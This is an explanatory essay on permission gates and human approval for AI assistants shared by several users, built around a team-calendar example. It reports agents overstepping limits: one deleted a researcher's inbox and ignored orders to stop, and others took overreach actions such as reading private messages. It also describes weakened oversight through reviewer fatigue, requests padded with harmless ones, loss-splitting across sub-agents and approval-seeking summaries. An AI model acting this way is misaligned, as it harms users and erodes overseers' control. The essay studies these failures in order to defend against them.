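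Desai and Riedl would rather build loyalty into the software than apply the law of human agents to it. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl propose adding loyalty and disclosure. In their example, a user asks for a record player under $450 and the agent buys one for $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent has been helpful, but it hasn't been loyal if its maker earns a commission from the more expensive shop. In legal terms, an agent that puts the deploying company first is that company's agent. Desai and Riedl also point out that OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines ranked the platform's and developer's instructions above the user's.

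These proposals are mainly about companies that profit at a user's expense. They would stop the operator from selling Ana's time to advertisers, but they give little guidance when Ben benefits. A duty to serve "the user" doesn't settle a conflict between two users. Kolt notes that one agent may act for several coprincipals and that the relationships can become hard to untangle, but offers no rule for choosing between the coprincipals.

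### MPAC step by step

The protocol in *MPAC*, published in April 2026, puts some rules about who may decide into software. It is meant for people who each have their own agent and no common superior. If Ana and Ben had separate agents working on one calendar, those agents would communicate through a program called the coordinator, which puts all changes in a single order. A dispute would go as follows:

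1. Each agent joins the session and requests a role. The coordinator grants only the roles that the session's policy allows, so Ben's agent can't appoint itself arbiter.
2. Ben's agent announces its intent before acting. The announcement states the goal, the resources it will touch (Tuesday at three), a priority and an expiry time. This step is compulsory in the protocol's "governance" profile and recommended in its simpler one.
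3. The coordinator compares the announced resources. If Ana's agent has already claimed that hour, the coordinator issues a conflict report with the parties, the type of conflict and its severity. Each agent marks the report as seen, accepted or disputed, and can give reasons.
4. Someone with the right role settles the conflict. At first this must be a participant with the role of owner or arbiter. If a participant escalates the dispute, only the designated recipient or an arbiter may settle it. The coordinator rejects a decision from anyone else, and each valid decision records who made it and at what stage.
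5. If nobody decides in time, the coordinator freezes the contested hour and rejects every change to it. It checks the hour itself, so an agent can't get round the freeze by leaving its announced intent out of the message.

The freeze, like any other delay, suits Ana better than Carla, whose treatment clashes with the current time. The protocol also requires approval in only one of its two modes, where the agent waits for authorisation before changing anything. In the other mode, the agent makes the change and then reports it.

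A team like Ana's faces two larger gaps. First, the coordinator looks for overlaps between declared resources, so it finds no conflict if Ana's agent never claimed the hour of the school run. Second, who may decide depends on a participant's role, not on whether they stand to gain. If the policy makes Ben an owner, he could settle the dispute in his own favour before Ana's agent escalates it. An operator would need to add a rule that disqualifies anyone who benefits.

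The protocol's benchmark measured speed. Three agents running on Anthropic's Claude reviewed related changes to a program, first one after another, as in human-mediated work, and then in parallel under the protocol. Total time fell from 131.8 to 27.4 seconds. Coordination time fell from 68.7 to 3.0 seconds, while the time spent waiting for the model's decisions barely changed. Each version was run only once. Part of the gain came from working in parallel, and the benchmark did not test agents working in parallel without the protocol.

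The benchmark did not measure whether the decisions were fair or whether any human would have accepted them. In a separate demonstration, a dispute did go to an arbiter, but the arbiter was another copy of Claude told to act like a judge. In another, agents for a father, a mother and a child disagreed about camping on the second day of a holiday, and settled on a hotel that day and camping the next. These demonstrations show that agents can exchange objections and reach a decision in this format, but not how well human arbiters would decide.

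### When one person can block everyone

If Ana's consent is always required, she can stop changes that would help everybody else. Vetoes also block more changes as groups grow. Suppose each person harmed by a change refuses 10% of the time, independently of the others. A change that harms five people then goes through 59% of the time, and one that harms forty goes through 1.5% of the time.

A person with a veto can also bargain with it. The new slot is worth 12 points to Ana's colleagues and leaves her 5 points worse off, so a favour worth 6 would more than make up for her loss. If she knows how much they want the slot, she could hold out for a favour worth 11.

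The operator can limit the problem by giving Ana a final veto over a short list of interests, such as her health, and escalating any other refusal to the lead or an arbiter, who hears why she refused and decides whether the move should go ahead anyway. *MPAC* also lets an agent dispute a change but not block it once an arbiter has ruled. Even the rules for lawyers don't give one client complete control. A client may withdraw consent at any time, but according to the Kansas comments, whether the lawyer can go on representing the other clients depends partly on what those clients reasonably expect and how much harm they would suffer.

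This solution relies on arbiters who sometimes side with the person who refused. If they approve nearly every override, Ana will learn that her answer makes no difference and may stop giving reasons. An operator can check for this by counting how often arbiters uphold a refusal.

### When people exaggerate

Once the approver compares Ana's 5 points with her colleagues' 12, Ana has a reason to claim that she would lose 13, and Ben has a reason to claim that he would gain 10. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for a robot that serves several people and has to learn what each of them wants. It applies a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 about voting and similar procedures. Roughly, if a procedure can lead to three or more outcomes and no one person dictates the result, people will sometimes do better by misrepresenting their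 preferences.

Suppose Ana and two colleagues vote on three time slots, with ties broken at random. Out of 100 points, Ana gives 50 to ten o'clock, 40 to two o'clock and 10 to four o'clock. One colleague votes for two o'clock and the other for four. If Ana votes honestly for ten, there is a three-way tie, worth 33.3 points to her on average. If she votes for two o'clock, it wins and she gets 40.

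The theorem does not apply to choices between two outcomes. If the assistant has already chosen one new slot, and the only question is whether to move the meeting there, nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. But a vote doesn't measure how much people care, and Ana would lose it four to one. If the approver adds up points instead, everyone's best strategy is to give their preferred option as many points as the scale allows, and the result is much the same as a vote.

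*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a follow-up with the same main title by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), proposes learning from choices that affect the people who make them. In what they call a collegial mechanism, people first act for themselves, and the robot infers their preferences from what they do. Suppose Ana has to hold one of her own meetings in whichever slot she votes for, and this matters to her as much as the final result. An honest vote is now worth 50 + 33.3 = 83.3 points and a tactical one 40 + 40 = 80, so she votes honestly. In this three-person vote, the share of possible preferences for which a tactical vote can benefit the voter falls from a third to a ninth.

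To rule out tactical voting altogether, the stakes in each person's own turn must be much higher. If people value each option at a whole number of points up to *M*, a false choice loses them at least 1 point in their own turn and gains them at most *M* in the final decision. Honesty is therefore always best if their own turn counts more than *M* times as much as the final decision. On a ten-point scale, Ana would have to care more than ten times as much about her own meeting as about the team's.

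In a milder version that is practical, however, the assistant can give more weight to what Ana did before the dispute, such as leaving at three every Tuesday for two years, than to the number she reports after hearing about Ben's request. Her habit shows that she leaves at three, but not how badly she needs to. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues prove that a robot that sees only each person's favourite option may keep choosing badly for the group, even if everyone is honest. The approver therefore still has to ask Ana why she leaves at three. Her answer is easier to check than a number of points, because the approver can look up a fact such as a school's closing time.

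Honest answers alone would not protect Ana, because the robot in both papers uses what it learns to maximise the group's total, which is higher if the meeting is moved.

### When the reasons are private

Suppose Carla, rather than Ben, asks for the new slot because of her medical treatment. Ana might readily agree if she knew the reason, but Carla doesn't want her colleagues to know. Without it, the request looks like a matter of convenience, and Ana will probably refuse. The same problem arises in the other direction if the assistant tells Ben about the school run when it asks whether he still wants the move.

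A human agent would have to tell Ana everything material to her decision and also keep Carla's confidence, and can't do both. Under the Kansas comments, a lawyer may not ask one client for consent if another client refuses to allow a disclosure that the first needs in order to decide. The California Lawyers Association also counts this among the conflicts that clients cannot waive. If the assistant followed that rule, it couldn't ask Ana for consent, and Carla would have to choose between her privacy and her treatment.

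The best remedy is to agree on the rules before anyone has a secret. A lawyer should tell joint clients at the outset that the lawyer will share relevant information with all of them, and will have to withdraw if one client wants to keep something important from another. In limited circumstances, properly informed clients can agree that the lawyer will keep certain things confidential, such as one partner's trade secrets in a joint venture. Ana's team could agree that the assistant will give only the general type of reason and someone in human resources will check the details. Ana would then read that a colleague has a confirmed medical reason. Her consent could still be valid, because the American Law Institute allows principals to say that they don't wish to know certain facts.

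In a team of five, though, the word "medical" may be enough to identify Carla. An arbiter who hears each of them in private can avoid this, but the approval is then the arbiter's ruling, not Ana's consent. The assistant could also reveal the reason if it knows it, since some models in Muses-Bench became worse at keeping secrets as a conversation went on. Carla can avoid that risk by explaining her treatment directly to the arbiter, so that the assistant receives only a yes or a no.

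## Writing the requirement into policies and software

Ana's team may agree that Ben's approval is never enough to move a meeting into her private hour, but this protects her only if something enforces the rule when Ben's message arrives. The model's developer can train it to follow general rules about asking for approval. The operator can write permission rules for its own agent and run a program that blocks calendar changes until an approver answers.

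### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, asks the assistant and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy" (OpenAI, 2025). The scope covers which goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. The assistant may not go outside the scope, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. It has to ask, and the original user or developer has to approve the change.

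This is a good rule for a product with one user. But in Ana's team the original user is Ben, who benefits from the move, so an agent following the rule could end up asking him for approval.

The same version does tell the assistant to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users, and to consider third parties' preferences when it interprets an instruction. For example, if a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant may suggest what to say but must not message the peer on its own initiative. These rules favour caution towards Ana, but they don't limit how much she may lose.

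The Spec uses a chain of command to resolve conflicting instructions. Root rules, which come only from the Spec, rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and guidelines that context can override. If two messages are at the same level, the later one takes precedence. Suppose Ana writes at nine that she needs three o'clock free, and Ben writes at ten that the meeting should move to three. If both messages have user authority, Ben's instruction replaces Ana's until she writes again. This rule is sensible when one person has changed their mind, but it is an arbitrary way to settle a disagreement between two people.

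OpenAI published an updated Spec on 29 October 2026 that reorganises the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work, which would cover Ana. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so the order of messages presumably still determines which of two users prevails.

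Mowshowitz also noticed that the section on controlling side effects had moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The move may matter little to someone working alone, who bears most of the side effects. But if Ben and Ana share an assistant, Ana could suffer side effects because Ben overrode the section.

An operator can prevent this by writing the approval requirement as a developer instruction, which outranks anything Ben types. But if the operator tells the assistant to ignore private hours, that instruction also outranks Ana's objection. Only rules above the developer's level could protect her from the operator. In the 2025 version, the root rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm, illegal acts and attempts to undermine the chain of command, so they are unlikely to cover a missed school run.

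Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. A model with good character might protect Ana in a case that no rule covers, but an operator will find it harder to predict when the model will ask for approval. In an example from Anthropic's description of trustworthy agents, a company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and Claude, which doesn't know the cap, pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy. Claude needs a fact and its user's permission to look it up, and nobody else stands to lose from the answer.

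Microsoft published its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. It applies to the company's in-house models, and Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that it should guide development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would help Ana after a refusal, because the assistant would have to report that it couldn't move the meeting, rather than cancel it and create a new one at the same hour. But these provisions concern people's control over a model and don't settle whose interests come first when two of those people disagree.

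Of these provisions, only OpenAI's rule about later messages would decide between two users of equal standing, and it would do so regardless of what either stands to lose. The operator therefore has to supply the missing rule, and can't assume that a model will follow it reliably. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

### Deny, ask and allow

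Some agents already come with software that applies an operator's rules. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, has allow, ask and deny rules for tools, commands, file paths and websites, which the application enforces (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). An allow rule lets the action go ahead, an ask rule holds it until a human answers, and a deny rule blocks it without asking anyone.

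Several rules may match the same action. In Yan's own system, the most restrictive one wins, so deny beats ask and ask beats allow. Suppose Ana's team has three rules:

- Allow changes to events on the team's calendars.
- Ask before moving anything into an hour that someone else has marked as private.
- Deny changes to someone else's medical appointments.

Ben's request matches the first two rules, so the assistant has to ask for approval. If he wanted to postpone Carla's treatment, the deny rule would block the change without sending it to an approver. Deny rules therefore suit the few overrides that the operator wants to rule out.

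This order of priority makes exceptions awkward. Suppose Ana has marked her lunch hour as private but agreed in advance that the weekly meeting may move there with a day's notice. A separate allow rule for this would have no effect because the ask rule would override it, so the operator has to put the exception inside the ask rule. This is inconvenient, but the alternatives are riskier. For example, if the newest rule took priority, someone who had never heard of the school run could remove Ana's protection by adding a broad allow rule.

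The operator must also decide what happens when no rule matches. Yan's system then asks a human, as it does when its classifier fails or reports low confidence. Asking by default is safer for Ana than allowing by default, but an operator with few rules will receive many requests.

### Triggers that leave out who pays

Most common approval triggers depend on the type of action, such as whether it deletes something, and ignore who it would harm. They can therefore stop Ben from doing something that affects only him, yet allow an action that harms Ana.

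| Trigger | Holds an action that costs Ana nothing | Misses an action that costs Ana something |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Ben submits his own expense claim, which is final | The weekly meeting moves to three, and anyone can move it back |
| Spending | Ben buys himself a train ticket | Ana gets the late shift, at no extra cost to the company |
| Deletion | Ben deletes an old draft of his own | A new call appears in Ana's private hour |
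| Low confidence | The assistant isn't sure which room Ben prefers | The assistant is sure that three o'clock suits most people |

Using all four triggers together wouldn't help, because moving Ana's meeting may set off none of them.

The request that the software receives often doesn't show who would lose by the action. A calendar tool might receive only the meeting's identifier and a new start time, with nothing to distinguish Ana from the four other attendees, who gain. The 2025 Model Spec suggests a structured record for an agent's scope, with fields for permitted tools, a latest time, a maximum cost, constraints on tools and additional details. None of the first four fields records who would lose. An operator could describe Ana's hour under "additional details", but a simple program can't check free text the way it can check a price.

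### Labelling tools by their consequences

Yan's system comes closer to what Ana needs, because one of its labels covers effects on other people. It is a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and the tools it uses, and it works with MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. When the agent asks which tools are available, the proxy reads each tool's name, description and input format, and a language model gives the tool three kinds of label:

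1. The type of action, such as reading, modifying, deleting, sending or spending. A tool can have several of these labels.
2. The sensitivity of the data, such as health, financial or location data.
3. Externality, meaning whether the tool affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world.

The proxy stores the labels. When the agent tries to use a tool, the proxy finds the rules that match the tool's labels and then forwards the request, holds it for a human or blocks it. So a person can write one rule that applies to email, chat and any other tool labeled as sending information.

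To test the labels, Yan collected 538 tools and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each tool independently and mostly agreed. Yan used 20 of the tools to improve the model's instructions and tested the final version on the other 100. The model chose the right main action for 90.0% of them and the exact set of action labels for 69.0%. It was right about data sensitivity 77.8% of the time and about externality 86.9%.

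The language model found the exact set of action labels for 72.5% of the 120 tools, compared with 43.3% for a search for words such as "delete" in the name or description, and 16.7% for broad read, write and administrator permissions. A language model is therefore a better choice than a list of keywords for an operator who has to label many unfamiliar tools.

Yan simulated rules that blocked a whole category of action, and the proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. At that rate, an agent with 50 such tools could still use about 7 of them. Sending uncertain cases to a human reduced the share that could pass without review to 11%, but raised unnecessary stops and prompts from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because the model often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

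The model also gave five of ten difficult tools inconsistent externality labels when it labelled each tool ten times. Ten clear tools always kept the same labels. Storing the first answer makes the proxy consistent but can preserve a mistake. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself. The tests did not include tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

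Even a perfect label would leave out too much in Ana's case. The proxy labels each tool rather than each use, so a tool that edits calendars has the same label whether the assistant is moving Ben's dentist appointment or Ana's school run. The externality label also groups effects on other people with effects on money and the physical world, and doesn't record whether those people gain or lose. An operator could use it to find the tools that need a closer check, but that check must examine the particular change. A scheduling assistant may have only a dozen tools, which a person can label in an afternoon.

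### A rule for Ana's meeting

A rule for the team's assistant could look like this:

```
WHEN    the action changes the calendar of anyone
        except the requesting user
AND     for that person, at least one of these is true:
          - the new time overlaps a private or unexplained block
          - the estimated loss is above 2 points
          - the running loss would rise above 4 points
UNLESS  that person agreed in advance to this type of change
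THEN    ask that person
        if they refuse or can't answer, ask the team lead
        if the lead gains from the change, ask another manager
A YES COVERS          this meeting, on this date, at this time, once
IF NOBODY ANSWERS     leave the meeting where it is
```

The software can check for a private block by reading the calendar. The rule treats an unexplained grey block the same way, because Ana may not have told the assistant what she does at three. The two conditions about points need an estimate, probably from the model, which may underestimate her loss or miss it. Since any one of the three conditions is enough to require approval, the hours she has blocked out stay protected even if the estimate is wrong.

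The rule leaves out the earlier condition that the team's total must rise, so the software can apply it without estimating what everyone gains.

The rule also depends on knowing who made the request. If the assistant has its own account, the calendar service receives the same name whether Ben or Ana asked for the change. The messaging software should attach the logged-in user's identity to each request. If the model supplies it instead, Ben could write "Ana asked me to move this", and the model might name Ana as the requesting user, in which case the rule would not require her approval.

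### From proposal to log

Once the rule matches, software has to keep the meeting in place until someone decides. The request passes through five stages:

1. **Proposed.** The assistant submits the exact change, and the gate checks it against the rules. Nothing on the calendar has changed.
2. **Held.** The meeting stays on all five calendars and no invitations go out. The approver receives the request. Meanwhile, the assistant can do other work or look for a slot that suits everybody.
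3. **Approved or rejected.** Only someone named in the rule can decide, and the gate identifies them by their login. If the deadline passes without an answer, the request expires.
4. **Executed.** After a yes, the gate checks that the change is still the one the approver saw, and releases it. If the update reaches three calendars and fails on the other two, the gate restores the old time on all five.
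5. **Logged.** The log records who asked, who stood to lose, what the approver saw, who decided and what happened, including after a rejection or an expiry.

The log should also include actions that no rule held for approval. If it records every calendar change, along with the people affected and the rules that matched, someone can check a sample for conflicts that never reached an approver.

Some preparation is useful before an agent asks for approval. The 2025 Model Spec recommends trying an action in a dry run and saving the previous state before an irreversible step. For a calendar change, a dry run could show Ana how her week would look, which is easier to judge than a message that the assistant wants to "optimise" the team's schedule.

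### Why the check sits outside the model

An operator could try to get the same result by telling the assistant to confirm before it acts. Yan reports that a safety researcher gave an open-source agent this instruction, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

The agent could delete messages whether or not the researcher had confirmed, so her protection depended on the model following her instruction to ask first. With a gate, the mail service would have received no delete command until she approved one. The incident involved no conflict between users, since the researcher gave the instruction and owned the messages. But a shared assistant has the same technical problem, and Ana is in a worse position because she may not be watching when it acts on Ben's request.

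*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for keeping the check separate from the agent. It proposes that embodied agents, which act in the physical world through robots, should plan and request actions while a separate layer of software decides whether those actions may proceed. An operator can then inspect and test the rules without understanding the model, and can keep them when changing models. The idea has older precedents, such as the Simplex architecture for control systems, in which a simple, well-tested controller can override a more capable but less trusted one.

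In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, Qin and colleagues' layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. They also compared it with five alternatives. Those with some form of governance were equally good at filtering actions before execution, but the new layer was better at handling problems after an action had started. When conditions changed during execution, it reduced the share of cases in which the robot unsafely carried on from 100% to 22.2%.

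The check before execution matters most for a meeting, so these results suggest that an operator doesn't need an elaborate system. They don't show that human approval protects anyone from a bad trade-off, because a simulation can test whether software holds an action for approval but not whether a person would decide correctly.

The gate works only if the assistant has no other way to change the calendar. Yan's prototype can cover only one tool server, so an agent connected to a second server could act there without going through the gate. An agent that can use a web browser might open the calendar's website. The operator therefore has to keep the calendar's password from the assistant and let it only propose changes. For its own long-running agents, OpenAI combines trusted control services, a sandbox that restricts what an agent's programs can reach, and automated review.

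Instructions to the model are still useful because the model, unlike the gate, can explain to Ana why Ben wants the move and suggest a better slot. A model that follows the rule will also propose fewer changes that the gate has to hold. The operator can give the model the same rule that the gate enforces, as long as Ana's protection doesn't depend on the model following it.

### Approval for one exact change

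If Ana agrees to a three o'clock meeting next Tuesday because her mother can collect her son that day, her approval shouldn't cover a second meeting that afternoon, or moving the first to half past three or to the following Tuesday.

Yan describes two research systems that reuse approvals. Conleash reuses an approval only within specified limits on the tool and the details of the request. Janus can turn one decision into a broader rule, but a test with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Conleash's narrower approach is better for losses to another user, because the reason for approving one may apply only once.

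The gate can enforce this with a fingerprint, a short code computed from all the details of the change. It computes the code when it sends the request and again just before execution. If the assistant has changed three o'clock to half past three in the meantime, the codes differ and the gate holds the new version for a new decision. The gate also marks each approval as used, so the assistant can't submit the same one twice.

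Circumstances can change even if the request doesn't. Ana might approve the move on Monday and learn on Wednesday that her mother is ill. She needs a way to withdraw her consent before the meeting moves, and the fingerprint should cover the part of her calendar that the decision depended on. If it covers too much, unrelated changes will invalidate approvals. Suppose each of the five calendars independently has a 20% chance of an unrelated change before execution. All five would stay the same only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time, so about two-thirds of approvals would need repeating. Checking only the affected hours avoids most of these repeats.

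Approvals also need an expiry time, because a user who agreed last month may not agree this week. The 2025 Model Spec applies a similar rule to an agent's whole task by requiring every scope to include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Approval for a calendar change could expire the evening before the meeting, or sooner if Ana asks.

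### When nobody answers

If the approver doesn't answer by the deadline, the gate should reject the move. Otherwise Ben could get the move approved by sending the request when everyone is busy.

The assistant would be unreliable if every unanswered request expired, so the rule should name a deputy. If the approver answers 80% of requests in time and the deputy independently answers 80% of the rest, only 4% expire. The deputy has to meet the same conditions as the approver, because if requests fall back to "anyone on the team", Ben will probably reply first.

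A deputy is not enough in Carla's case, because leaving the meeting unchanged harms her. The operator could let the assistant make a temporary arrangement that keeps everyone above their floor, such as recording the meeting for Carla until somebody decides. If no such arrangement exists, the software should contact the deputy well before the treatment begins.

### Approval through sub-agents

An assistant may divide its work among sub-agents, with one looking for free slots, for example, while another sends invitations. The 2025 Model Spec prohibits an assistant from creating sub-agents without authorisation, and requires any it does use to stay within the same scope and obey later changes, including orders to stop. Mowshowitz reports that the new version also tells the model not to get round restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly.

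The easiest way to apply this in software is to send every sub-agent's proposed change through the same gate. The request must still identify Ben when it reaches the gate. Otherwise, the gate may record the main assistant as the requesting user, with no record that Ben is the person who benefits.

A sub-agent's report that a user has approved should not count as approval. A sub-agent that reports "Ana is fine with three o'clock" may have misunderstood her or inferred her consent from an empty calendar. Under the 2025 Model Spec, messages from the assistant and its tools have no authority of their own. The gate should likewise accept Ana's approval only from her own login.

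Sub-agents can also split a large loss into small ones. Suppose five of them each propose a change that takes 1 point from Ana. Each change is within the limit of 2, but together they take 5 points, which is over the cumulative budget of 4. If each sub-agent keeps its own count, none will detect this. Even a shared count can fail if all five read it at the same moment, find a running loss of zero and go ahead. The gate therefore has to process the changes one at a time and add each loss to Ana's total before checking the next. It would then release four changes and hold the fifth for approval.

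## What human reviewers catch when an agent asks

Once the gate has held a change, Ana's protection depends on whoever reads the request. If the team lead approves it without noticing the school run, Ana loses the hour even though the software worked correctly. There is little evidence on how often approvers stop bad trade-offs between users, but much more on how often people stop a coding agent from running a dangerous command. The coding evidence is mostly discouraging.

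### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

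Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which an automated check reviews commands instead of the user. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the whole comparison:

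| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Adding their answers to the check's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. So in this experiment, people weren't noticing a kind of danger that the software overlooked.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to human review in general. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and some may have guessed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment could do real harm. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

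The check still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through, as the developer Simon Willison pointed out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Data from ordinary use, where people have something to lose, suggest the same. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and 62% have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users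 chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of them probably just preferred another approach, so 39% doesn't measure how often users catch problems. Still, people who reject that many plans are clearly reading them. A request to move Ana's meeting could be more like a plan than a shell command, since the lead can understand it and may have an opinion about it.

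### Eighteen decisions about a trip

Human reviewers did much better in Yan's August 2026 user study. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

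Yan compared three permission designs. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

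The people who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. The second group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, and those who wrote their own rules blocked 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers' rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points).

The rules did little because most of them only told the assistant to ask. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". When the assistant asked, participants usually agreed. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

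| Overreach action | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people with an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
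| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

The two columns aren't fully comparable, because people who chose "never" got no prompt. For reading private messages, this removed many of the strictest people from the second column. It can't explain the whole gap, though. For sending and publishing, 31 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask", and 15 of them approved the public post. Even if the other four would all have refused, the group's approval rate would be 43%, twice the rate among people who judged every action.

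Yan's study can't show why, but perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Before the simulated day, some participants had said the assistant should never do certain things, but they approved 24 of 56 such actions when it asked. All three groups reported feeling in control, so an operator can't rely on approvers to notice that their review has become weak.

In Yan's study, people who answered every prompt stopped about 60% of the overreach, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they read descriptions in plain language. They answered at most 18 prompts, 7 of them overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People's catch rate therefore varies, and it probably depends a great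 deal on how the operator sets up the gate.

Neither study put the approver in the team lead's position. In Yan's study, the participants themselves would have lost money or privacy from five of the seven overreach actions, which gave them a reason to refuse, although nothing real was at stake. The lead won't lose anything if Ana's meeting moves.

### Why people say yes

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with answering many requests. Something similar may happen over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and their comments per review fell by 22%.

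Habituation seems a likelier explanation for the rise in approval than better code. Approval rose more with each reviewer's experience than with the date, and approval of code written by humans in the same projects fell. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Better code could still explain part of the rise, since the agents received updates during the period and the study didn't measure code quality directly. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests sat in a queue, so the delay isn't evidence of more careful review.

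Asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe if each request tires the approver. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, after which the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending all 125 actions to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Someone could exploit this fatigue by submitting dozens of harmless requests before a harmful one. A user with many meetings to arrange could also tire the approver without meaning to.

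Turan assumed the shape of the decline, so the simulation shows what would happen if people tired in this way, not that they do. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, while Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, but fatigue during the session can explain at most 12 percentage points of their miss rate.

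Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain the information the approver needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, 105 of which involved user review. In 80 of those, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Likewise, a lead who sees only "Move weekly meeting to 15:00?" learns nothing about Ana, however carefully they read it.

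Even a clear request can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. A lead with this bias reads that Ana will lose an hour with her son, but supposes that the assistant must have taken it into account. A shorter queue might help a lead who is too tired to read that detail, but it would do little to correct automation bias.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle. Before Ana's team had an assistant, the lead arranged meetings by asking around, and so knew who had to leave at three. After a year of automatic scheduling, the lead may no longer know this when a request about the school run arrives.

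In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extend this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent takes critical judgement, knowledge of the task and awareness of what is happening. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves, but now the agent does the work and the overseer approves a stream of mostly harmless requests. Training can also make the decline worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate the agent, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that lead tired people to approve requests even more readily.

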